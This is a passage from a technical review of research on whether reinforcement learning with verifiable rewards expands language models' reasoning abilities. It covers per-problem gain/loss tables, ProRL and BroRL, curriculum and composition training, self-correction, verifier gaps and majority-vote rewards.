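A test leaves little room for improvement if the base model can already solve nearly every problem. With 8,192 tries per problem, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 498 of the 500 problems in MATH500 and all 40 in AMC23, so no training method could have added more than two problems. An average score can also stay the same when the model stops solving some problems and starts solving others.

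Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, dealt with both difficulties by tracking each problem separately. They sampled from each model before and after reinforcement learning, usually thousands of times per problem, and sorted the problems into four groups by whether both versions, only the earlier one, only the later one, or neither ever solved them. The tests covered mathematics, programming, science, logic and factual questions.

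| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion weights | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

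Every model lost more problems than it gained, even though its accuracy on a single try improved. A model tested twice with no training in between would also gain and lose some problems by chance, but in roughly equal numbers. Chance could explain Phi-4's 16 gained and 23 lost, but not ProRL's 36 gained and 163 lost.

Part of the imbalance arises because the starting model had about three times as many problems to lose as to gain, having already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 before ProRL. After training, it no longer solved 6.4% of the problems it had solved before, and it solved 4.3% of those it had not. These rates are much closer than the raw counts. About a quarter of the losses outside mathematics came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, so those losses are weak evidence about reasoning. Still, few new abilities appeared, even though the 841 unsolved problems left plenty of room for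 them.

Results also depend on when in training the model is tested. Wu and colleagues tracked a smaller training run on a set of olympiad problems. After 30 steps, the model could solve 13 problems it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve 22 that it previously could. After 300 steps, it had gained five and lost 61. On AIME 2025, it was ahead of its starting point for part of the run but behind by the end.

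### Why training can lose a solution

RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model trains on solutions it has just written, so training cannot directly reinforce a solution the model never writes. This makes gains rare, but it does not explain the losses on its own.

Wu and colleagues show that an ideal update, one that takes every possible solution into account, would multiply the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so it would not favor one over another. Suppose a model uses method A 9% of the time and method B 1% of the time, and both give the right answer. If the update raises total accuracy from 10% to 50%, A should rise to 45% and B to 5%.

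A real update uses only a few samples. Method B is missing from 85% of groups of 16, while A appears in most of them. Training therefore keeps making A more likely, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, B tends to become less likely along with the wrong answers. The model can still solve this problem with A, but it may stop solving other problems that can be solved only with B, even as its overall accuracy rises.

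Training can also make a solution the model never sampled more likely, because the probability of every solution depends on the same weights. This happened with the rewriting puzzles that Abdulsalam and colleagues studied, where shortcuts learned on easier problems let the model solve harder ones. But the model must at least sample something that shares that solution's useful steps.

### Less variety or less ability?

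A trained model might do worse at large k because it has become repetitive, without having forgotten how to solve anything. Wu and colleagues measured how widely each model's final answers varied over 32 tries, using

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of tries that gave a particular answer. ProRL's average fell from 1.30 to 0.66. That is roughly the difference between spreading the tries evenly over 3.7 answers and spreading them over 1.9. Meanwhile, the model became slightly less predictable from one token to the next. It was wording its solutions more freely but reaching the same few answers, so extra tries were less likely to turn up a new one.

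Loss of variety is only part of the explanation, since Yue and colleagues could not close the whole gap by making the trained model's output more random. Developers can also protect variety during training, as Zhao and colleagues did with a stronger penalty for drift. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a small change to an ordinary reinforcement learning method so that it optimizes for success within k tries instead of success on a single try.

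Supervised training can also avoid the net loss. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, with 256 tries per problem, the model gained 28 solvable problems and lost 18 after imitation, but gained 12 and lost 34 after reinforcement learning.

Some reported losses are too small to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from one inexpensive experiment that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand". Single-try accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test with 30 problems, that drop would be a difference of one problem.

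### Training for longer

Most of the runs behind the sceptical results were short and used only mathematics. With ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA tested whether a longer and more varied run would do better. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the company's report, the team started with a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1 and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

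Long training runs tend to stall because the model settles on a narrow set of outputs, which leaves little for GRPO to compare. The team sampled at a high temperature, skipped problems that the model always or never solved, and let unlikely tokens gain probability faster than usual. They kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and replaced it with a more recent copy whenever performance stalled or declined. Single-try accuracy rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles.

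The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates them and checks the answers. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, retested the trained and original models on some of these puzzles with far more tries. The middle column of this table gives the smallest number of tries, among those they tested, at which the original model matched the trained model's one-try score.

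| Puzzle | One try: original / trained | Tries the original needed to match | Many tries: original / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% (4,096 tries) |
| Colouring a graph, hard version | 12% / 96% | 1,024 | 100% / 100% (2,048) |
| Planning how to move boxes | 2% / 10% | 16 | 35% / 49% (16,384) |
| Finding the pattern in a row of digits | 1% / 4% | 4 | 57% / 68% (2,048) |
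| Working out family relationships | 14% / 84% | 64 | 100% / 88% (1,024) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% / 28% | 64 | 40% / 30% (1,024) |

Colouring a graph means giving each node a colour so that no two connected nodes match. On graphs with 20 nodes, the trained model led the original by 71 points at 256 tries but by only 10 at 4,096. The result at 256 tries alone would have looked like a striking example of a new ability. On the box puzzle, by contrast, the original model needed only 16 tries to match the trained model's score on one try, but it was still 15 points behind after 16,384.

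The checker had also rejected some of the original model's answers because of their formatting, such as fractions in the wrong notation or spaces between the letters of a palindrome. ProRL had learned the expected format by training on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before making this comparison, so it is fairer to the original model than the usual scoring. They suggest that the remaining gains come partly from combining steps more reliably, as in the string-function experiments, and partly from better formatting.

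ProRL stalled at around 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the stalled model and sampled 512 solutions per problem instead of 16. Their reasoning follows from the example with methods A and B. A token with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. They prove that, in a simplified version of a single update, only unsampled tokens can reduce the total probability of correct tokens, and that this effect shrinks as the group grows.

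| Training after the stall | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 samples per problem, 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 samples per problem, 123 hours | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 samples per problem, 174 hours | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from insufficient exploration, not from a basic limit of reinforcement learning. The model did start improving again, but its single-try scores rose by only one or two points. This gain is evidence that larger groups make training more productive, but not that the model could now solve problems that were previously out of reach.

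### Aiming at the unsolved problems

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to move the boundary directly. Their method repeats three stages:

1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times, and a program sorts the problems by how many tries the first success took.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to a few dozen problems near the limit, including some that the model never solved, and the model trains on them.
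3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes unsolved ones but usually also enough solvable ones to provide a learning signal.

Each new round starts with a new set of tries, so the selection changes as the model improves. Three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. After the three rounds, the models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems that they had originally failed in all 256 tries. They now failed all 256 tries on 38 problems that they had originally solved.

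The clearest gains came on hard competition problems. The curriculum raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 45.6%, while ordinary RLVR left it unchanged. For Llama 3.1, ordinary RLVR cut pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%.

The teacher provides the first solutions to problems the model can't solve, so the model isn't improving entirely by itself. Each round used only 20 to 43 of these solutions, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses. However, Cai and colleagues do not report how well the model would have done with the teacher's solutions but without the reinforcement learning.

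Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge difficult mathematics, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try here and only 15% of MATH500. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a distilled model less than a fifth of its size averaged 31% on AIME 2024 and 85% on MATH500. Something in the test, perhaps a tight limit on length, probably lowered the larger model's scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer under those conditions.

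### Starting before pretraining ends

The result also depends on what counts as the "base model". In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone, imitation of worked solutions, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

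Reinforcement learning alone, applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raised single-try accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially, so the model was solving problems it had previously failed in all 32 tries.

When imitation came first, it raised pass@32 a great deal, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. A researcher who treated the model after imitation as the base model would see only sharpening, even though the finished model could solve many more problems than the original pretrained model. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after imitation, reinforcement learning mainly refines methods the model has already been shown, whereas without imitation the model has to find its own.

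They go further and attribute the sharpening effect largely to the imitation stage. That stage can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues' curves also crossed for base models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. However, those models' pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect.

The evidence for expansion is also limited because the comparison stops at k = 32 samples. In many of the earlier comparisons, the base model overtook the trained one only after dozens or hundreds of tries, so a lead at k = 32 could disappear with more samples. The main results also leave out some runs on the earliest copies that failed, depending on the random starting conditions. In one of these runs, pass@32 got worse. Reinforcement learning alone was also less effective on the harder MATH problems.

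### Which results survive a change of measure

The best-supported finding is that training improves accuracy on a single try. The improvement appears in nearly all of these comparisons, and on AIME it remains even when both the answer and the reasoning must be correct. For hard graph colouring, it saves the user about a thousand tries per problem, which is useful whether or not it counts as a gain in ability.

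The net loss of problems at large k is real for several common training recipes, since it also appears in programming and in puzzles that are hard to solve by luck. But it disappears on AIME under the stricter count, and Cai and colleagues' curriculum reversed it with a little help from a teacher. The loss therefore seems to result from how developers usually train these models, and there is no good reason to think reinforcement learning must cause it.

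Training added some ability at every budget tested. Even ProRL v1 solved 36 problems that its starting model had failed in at least a thousand tries each. But a few hundred tries are not enough to show that training adds large new abilities. The rewriting experiment provides stronger evidence, because its base model probably would not have caught up on the hardest problems with a somewhat larger budget.

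## What a model needs before training can add something new

Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* reported a similar experiment in which reinforcement learning failed to do this. Both studies used invented tasks whose steps the researchers controlled, so the results probably differ because the models had different abilities before reinforcement learning began.

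Qu built on this idea with a framework that classifies starting models by how often they produce whole solutions and how well they perform each step separately.

### Whole solutions and separate skills

Full-solution support is the rate at which the model already produces complete, correct solutions. Researchers estimate it by drawing as many samples per problem as they can and calculating pass@k with k set to that number. Qu also recommends reading some of the successful solutions, since lucky guesses can inflate the estimate.

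Primitive coverage measures how reliably the model performs the separate operations a solution needs. For each operation, the researchers give the model the intermediate result it needs, tell it which operation to perform, and record how often it succeeds. Coverage is the lowest of these success rates, because one unreliable operation makes the whole solution unreliable. If a solution needs three operations that the model performs correctly 99%, 95% and 20% of the time, coverage is 20%.

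Together, the two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Whole solutions | Separate skills | What reinforcement learning should do | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | Raise pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large k only a little | More of the same training |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Raise both, if it finds any successes | Combined examples, easier problems first, partial credit |
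| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one unreliable | Little or nothing | Teaching the missing skill first |

A model might also solve whole problems while failing tests of the separate skills. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed. The model may be using a different method from the one the researchers expected, or it may have memorised the answers.

The boundaries between regimes are not sharp, and Qu has no principled way to set them.

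### A test with two operations

Qu tested the framework on five-digit strings with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

Three small language models first went through supervised training. Some versions learned only F, while others learned both operations. Some versions then also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Finally, every version received the same 150 GRPO updates. The table gives accuracy on a single try before and after those updates, averaged over three runs:

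| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

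The models that had learned both operations performed each one almost perfectly, but without examples combining them, none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries. Two of the three then gained nothing from reinforcement learning. With 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make existing successes reliable. With 300 examples, Qwen3's pass@64 started at 75% and rose by only 11 points, while its pass@1 rose by 24, as expected in the amplification regime.

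Gemma improved without any combined examples, even though it too had failed every test problem. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. At that rate, a set of 150 test problems would contain no solvable problem about 64% of the time, so Gemma's zero on the test was weak evidence that it never combined the operations. However, Qu found this explanation only after seeing the result, and does not give the same count for the two models that failed to improve.

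The results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a skill if the model sometimes produces a complete solution to a training problem, but stalls if the model never does. It stalls because, when only complete solutions earn a reward, GRPO makes no update from a group of attempts with no successes. The model needs these initial successes only on the training problems. It can then go on to solve harder problems that it had never solved before, as happened with the rewriting puzzles.

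Whether a rare kind of solution ever appears in training depends on the size of the run. R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million solutions, so a kind that appears once in a million tries would have turned up about five times. A run of 150 updates would very probably not produce it, so a much larger run might keep improving where a small experiment stalls.

The tests of separate skills were less useful for prediction. The versions that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples scored 0% or 1% when asked to perform G alone, which suggested they lacked a necessary skill. Reinforcement learning still raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%, so they could evidently perform G in the middle of a solution but not on its own. Qu accepts that these experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

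### Why some right answers teach nothing

*Select and Improve* used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of several steps from a starting number, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

The test of combination used chains of three to five of these problems, in which the model needed each answer to solve the next problem. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model was trained only on single problems, and another was also trained on two-problem chains. Only the second version improved.

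Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs of functions, and their starting model could already solve about 5% of three-function problems. *Select and Improve* went straight from single problems to chains of three to five, where the model may have had no successes to learn from. If so, that would explain why the two results differ. Confirming it would require starting reinforcement learning on two-part chains with a model that had never been trained on one, which *Select and Improve* did not do.

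Another experiment in the paper shows that occasional right answers are not enough. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to work forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both, on problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine steps:

| Method learned beforehand | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
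| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that could only work forwards found the starting number 10.7% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of GRPO groups of eight contain at least one success, so the model received plenty of rewards. It still did not improve, probably because most of its successes were guesses. These problems have only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9.1% of the time, and rewarding a guess does not make any useful step more common. The rule should therefore require that successes come from something the model can repeat.

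The model that had learned both methods at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 updates, it learned which method suited which problem, and this accounted for most of its improvement. Its skill at carrying out each method improved more slowly, and only when the training problems were harder than those it had already practised. Further reinforcement learning on two-to-five-step problems made both single-method models slightly worse at longer problems.

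### Equal scores, different gains

Two models can also start with similar scores for different reasons. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, a model might have to name the occupation of a new chief editor's business partner. It reads the editor's name in a passage, then has to recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B practised recalling facts and reading them from passages as separate tasks, while another practised questions that combined the two skills. The hardest test used kinds of relationship that appeared in none of the practice questions. After reinforcement learning on combined questions, the first version's score on this test rose from 22% to 51%, and the second's rose from 26% to 33%.

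Both versions solved some problems at the start, so the simple rule doesn't explain why their gains differed so much. With repeated sampling, the model with separate skills was still well ahead of its own starting point at 512 tries per question, while the model with combined practice had lost its lead by 32. According to the paper, practising combined questions led the model to memorise particular chains of relationships, and rewarding a memorised chain doesn't help with a new one.

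The remaining mistakes support this account. Before reinforcement learning, the version with separate skills made its first error about 19% of the way through the reasoning, usually at a fact from the passage. On questions it still got wrong afterward, the first error came about 72% of the way through, usually at a fact it had to recall. The model had become much better at moving between the passage and its memory, and recall was now its main weakness.

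The paper calls mastery of both skills a strict prerequisite, which is a somewhat stronger claim than its evidence supports. Supervised training on a mixture of separate and combined questions, without any reinforcement learning, reached 43% on the hardest test. So a good mixture of examples can teach a model much of the ability to combine skills without reinforcement learning. The simple rule gives a minimum condition for improvement, but how much a model improves also depends on how it produces its first successes.

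### Practising the parts or the whole

Separate practice was a good foundation in that experiment, but the model still had to practise combined questions afterwards. He and colleagues use a bound to explain why practice transferred poorly from single operations to sequences but well in the other direction:

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C depends on how often each situation arises during a combined task relative to how often it arose during practice. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, so a 1% error rate could become a 20% failure rate over 20 steps. The failure rate can be much higher if combined tasks lead to situations that were rare during practice. Suppose a model makes a mistake only when it deletes the last item in a list, and such deletions make up 1% of its practice problems. It scores 99% on single operations but fails every combined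 task that includes such a deletion.

Transfer from combined tasks to single operations is easier because a combined task starts with a single operation. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, the model can't fail at first steps more often than at whole tasks. A model that does well on combined tasks must therefore also do well on single operations, at least in the situations where combined tasks begin.

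The difference was largest on tasks that split a calculation into branches and later merged the results. Every version performed the single operations almost perfectly, but practising only those operations left accuracy near zero on larger combined tasks. Similarly, in a small test with software tools, practising requests that needed one tool did little for requests that needed several, while practising requests that needed several helped with both.

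How the steps fit together also matters in the Countdown number puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* was right 88% of the time when its solution divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. The paper attributes this gap to the model having to write the division sign before it has worked out the complicated part that follows.

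In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary mathematics problems to get more training out of them. When they trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 12,000 problems from MATH, the share of problems it solved correctly in all eight attempts rose from almost zero to about 75%. Only about 5% of problems had no correct solution. The model was running out of useful training problems mainly because it had already learned to solve them.

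To fix this, they joined two easy problems into a harder one. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. A language model then replaces a 1 in the second problem with Y and adds the condition that Y is 6 less than the first answer. The joined problem has the same final answer as the original second problem, so the existing answer key still works.

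Xu and colleagues then tested the trained models on three-part problems:

| Model size | After training on original problems | After training on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

None of these models had trained on three-part problems, so they had learned something about linking problems that carried over to longer chains. But even the models trained on the original problems could solve many three-part ones, so the results show a large extension of an existing skill. The results are also averages for a single try, and the other models might have caught up if given hundreds of tries.

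The training helped with ordinary mathematics too. With the same number of training problems, two-part training raised the 4-billion-weight model's AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 27.3%. A longer course that moved from single problems to two-part and then three-part ones raised the score to 37.9%. Training on pairs of unlinked problems left the model worse overall than ordinary training. Giving the model the first answer removed the benefit, so the gain depended on the model working out one result and using it in the next problem.

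### Problems that need a different method

Linking familiar steps is easier than finding a new kind of method. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) paired training problems with test problems for which the method that works in training fails or becomes impractical. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time.

In one pair, the training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. A model can solve this by going through the possible numbers of Cs. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through cases is now impractical, but subtraction gives the answer quickly. Without a limit on copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three words that repeat a single letter exceed the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

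Training greatly improved accuracy on the familiar problems, but accuracy on the test problems stayed near zero in most of the seven settings. The only notable gain on the test problems was 10 points, in a setting where the model was still using the familiar method and the problems were simple enough for that method to work. In a matrix setting, accuracy rose by 56 points on familiar problems but fell from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a new approach.

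Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning struggles to produce new strategies. However, they trained the model only on problems that the familiar method could solve, so the training never rewarded it for finding another. The results are good evidence that practising old strategies does not by itself produce new ones, but they do not show whether a model would find a new strategy if its training problems required one.

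In *RL Grokking Recipe*, partial credit led a model to a strategy for programming tasks it had always failed, which gives some reason to think training can add something new. Partial credit can reward progress before the model has produced any complete solution, so the model doesn't have to solve a task before it can start learning from it.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy on most of the combined problems rose by only a few points. This matches what He and colleagues found with data structures.

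### Where the first successes come from

If reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, earlier training usually has to supply them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) examined what their small transformer had to see in pretraining before it could discover shortcuts in the rewriting puzzles. They pretrained several versions on data that varied in how strongly it favoured contractions, the steps that shorten a word.

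Favouring contractions makes them more common overall and more likely to come one after another. If C is a contraction and E an expansion, the sequences CCCEEE and CECECE have the same number of contractions, but only CCCEEE has several in a row. To separate these two effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control dataset with the same overall share of contractions as one of the other datasets but fewer consecutive ones.

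The versions trained on more consecutive contractions developed shortcuts earlier in reinforcement learning and used them more. The control version did much worse than the version with the same overall share of contractions, and behaved like one trained on fewer of them. Training on examples that reduced a word over several steps in a row helped because it gave the model a procedure that reinforcement learning could later shorten. A model without that training may also finish fewer solutions and so receive fewer rewards, which would fit the simple rule.

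Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar requirement in pretrained language models. They identified four habits that help a model improve through reinforcement learning:

- checking its own results;
- backtracking when an approach fails;
- setting subgoals;
- working backwards from the goal.

Models that rarely showed these habits at the start gained less from the same training. After Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned such models to encourage the habits, reinforcement learning produced large gains. They therefore regard the habits as a cause of improvement, not just a sign of a generally more capable model. Qu adds that further pretraining on text rich in these habits had a similar effect on a model that had stopped improving.

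These habits could help as the simple rule suggests, because a model that detects a mistake and backtracks will sometimes turn a failed attempt into a success that training can reward. But Gandhi and colleagues expect the most helpful habits to depend on the task, and they leave open which ones matter for programming, games and creative writing.

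## Improvement without outside checks on the answers

In nearly all the training described so far, something outside the model was used to determine which answers were right. Even STaR, which trains a model on its own explanations, uses an answer key to select them. For many questions nobody has a key or a test, so a model can improve on them only by judging its own answers. But the same weights then produce and judge the answers, so a misunderstanding that leads to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right to the model.

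### Correcting an answer within one run

The most direct approach is to ask a model to check its answer and try again. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not yet correct their own reasoning this way (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*). Models could often fix an answer when told accurately what was wrong, but several researchers doubted that they could find their own mistakes.

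Small models still have trouble improving through their own reasoning. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on arithmetic and logic questions. When a model answered incorrectly, they showed it its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and a second try without a hint would probably have produced part of that gain. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

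Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its mistake when given the correct answer won't be able to explain it without the answer. They also found that reasoning models gained no more than ordinary ones, but this comparison is less convincing because they limited the models to between 256 and 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often need several thousand.

To correct a mistake, a model has to find it and then act on what it found. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the second step separately. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. It then wrote feedback on another model's wrong answers without revealing the final answer, and the other model had up to ten attempts.

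Good feedback helped a lot. With it, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, nearly 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback it received. On AIME, even the best models stopped 15 to 25 points short of that score.

Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, sort the errors that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts. On each of four tests, o4-mini attributed at least 62% of the errors to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two rejected options instead of ruling them out. Discarding repeated answers improved the scores but did not close the gap. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained the problem. All these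 models date from the first half of 2025, so the shortfall may well be smaller today.

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, got much better results from stronger reasoning models by having them keep notes on their failures. Each round has three stages:

1. The model writes one or more solutions, each following a different strategy.
2. It picks the best solution without seeing the correct answer.
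3. It compares the other solutions with the best one, adds what went wrong to a short list of things to avoid, and plans new strategies.

Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, scored 100% on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 after 64 rounds, with a majority vote over the rounds. The gain on the 2025 exam was small, because an ordinary majority vote over 64 separate solutions already gave 96.7% and 93.3%, one and two problems short of a perfect score. When Zhuang and colleagues ran their method three times, each model missed one problem in one of the runs.

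Voting works well on AIME because wrong answers tend to vary widely, while correct solutions all give the same number. Programs can't be compared this way, since two correct programs may look different. On 203 hard programming problems, the model therefore wrote its own tests, and a computer ran the candidate programs on them. Over eight rounds, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, and the accuracy of o3, another OpenAI model, rose from 57.1% to 71.9%.

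For o4-mini, the notes and strategies added 3.0 points and running the tests added 7.4, so most of the gain came from a partial outside check. Running each program showed what it did, but nobody supplied the correct outputs.

The notes could still lead to solutions that plain repetition missed. One problem asks how to turn one row of 0s and 1s into another with the smallest total penalty, where each flip adds a larger penalty when the row contains more 1s. The model had failed it in ten separate attempts, and it failed again in the first four rounds of the new method. By then it had written in its notes that it had never considered flipping digits that were already correct. In the fifth round it solved the problem by temporarily turning some of those 1s into 0s, which reduced the penalty for the other flips. Zhuang and colleagues count 36 problems of this kind. However, the method also failed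 on about a quarter of the problems that o4-mini solved without it.

None of this changes the weights, so the model loses its notes when it moves to the next problem. These models probably learned much of the self-checking they use here from earlier reinforcement learning with answer keys.

### Judging better than answering

For lasting improvement, a model has to train on its own judgements, which can help only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Yuda Song and colleagues turned this condition into a measurement in *Mind the Gap* (2024). The model answers a set of questions, judges its own answers and keeps those it rates highly. The generation–verification gap is then

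gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

If the gap is positive, the kept answers are better training material than the model's ordinary output. If it is zero, they are no better than answers chosen at random, and if it is negative, the model has kept the worse answers.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, report figures from which the gap is easy to calculate. They had two of Google's Gemma 3 models judge 100 answers to logic puzzles, half of them correct, before and after one round of training on their own judgements:

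| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, before | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 52% | 2 points |
| 1 billion weights, after | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 62% | 12 points |
| 4 billion weights, before | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 55% | 5 points |
| 4 billion weights, after | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 78% | 28 points |

Both models at first judged barely better than chance, and both improved. This makes a self-sustaining loop more plausible, since a better judge should produce better training material for the next round. But the puzzles came from the training set, so the models may have improved less on new ones.

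A larger model isn't always a better judge of its own work. *Mind the Gap* measured relative gaps on GSM8K for several sizes of Qwen1.5. With one quick method of judging, the gap was 7.5% for the model with 7 billion weights but −6.1% for the 14 billion one. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, the gap was positive for every model with more than half a billion weights, but never more than 4%.

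How much a model gains from checking its own answers also depends on the kind of problem. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, point out that testing a program is often easier than writing it, but checking a sum takes about as much work as adding the numbers. A model checking its own arithmetic therefore has little advantage over the model that did it.

### How voting can reinforce a mistake

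Researchers often use a majority vote in place of an answer key when checking an answer is no easier than solving the problem. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the most common answer.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Suppose a model answers 20 times and says 10 cents nine times, 5 cents six times and something else five times. The majority vote marks 10 cents as correct. Under GRPO, each of those nine wrong answers gets an advantage of +1.11, while the six correct ones get −0.90. With an answer key, the correct ones would get +1.53 and all the others −0.65.

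Now add a second question on which the model is right nine times and makes its most common mistake six times. If training continues until the model always gives its majority answer, the result is:

| Question | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 30% | 0% |
| Second question | 45% | 100% |
| Average | 37.5% | 50% |

Training has raised average accuracy, but the model can now solve only one of the two questions within 20 tries, whereas before it could solve both. Another round of voting won't correct the mistake, because all 20 answers now agree, so GRPO makes no update.

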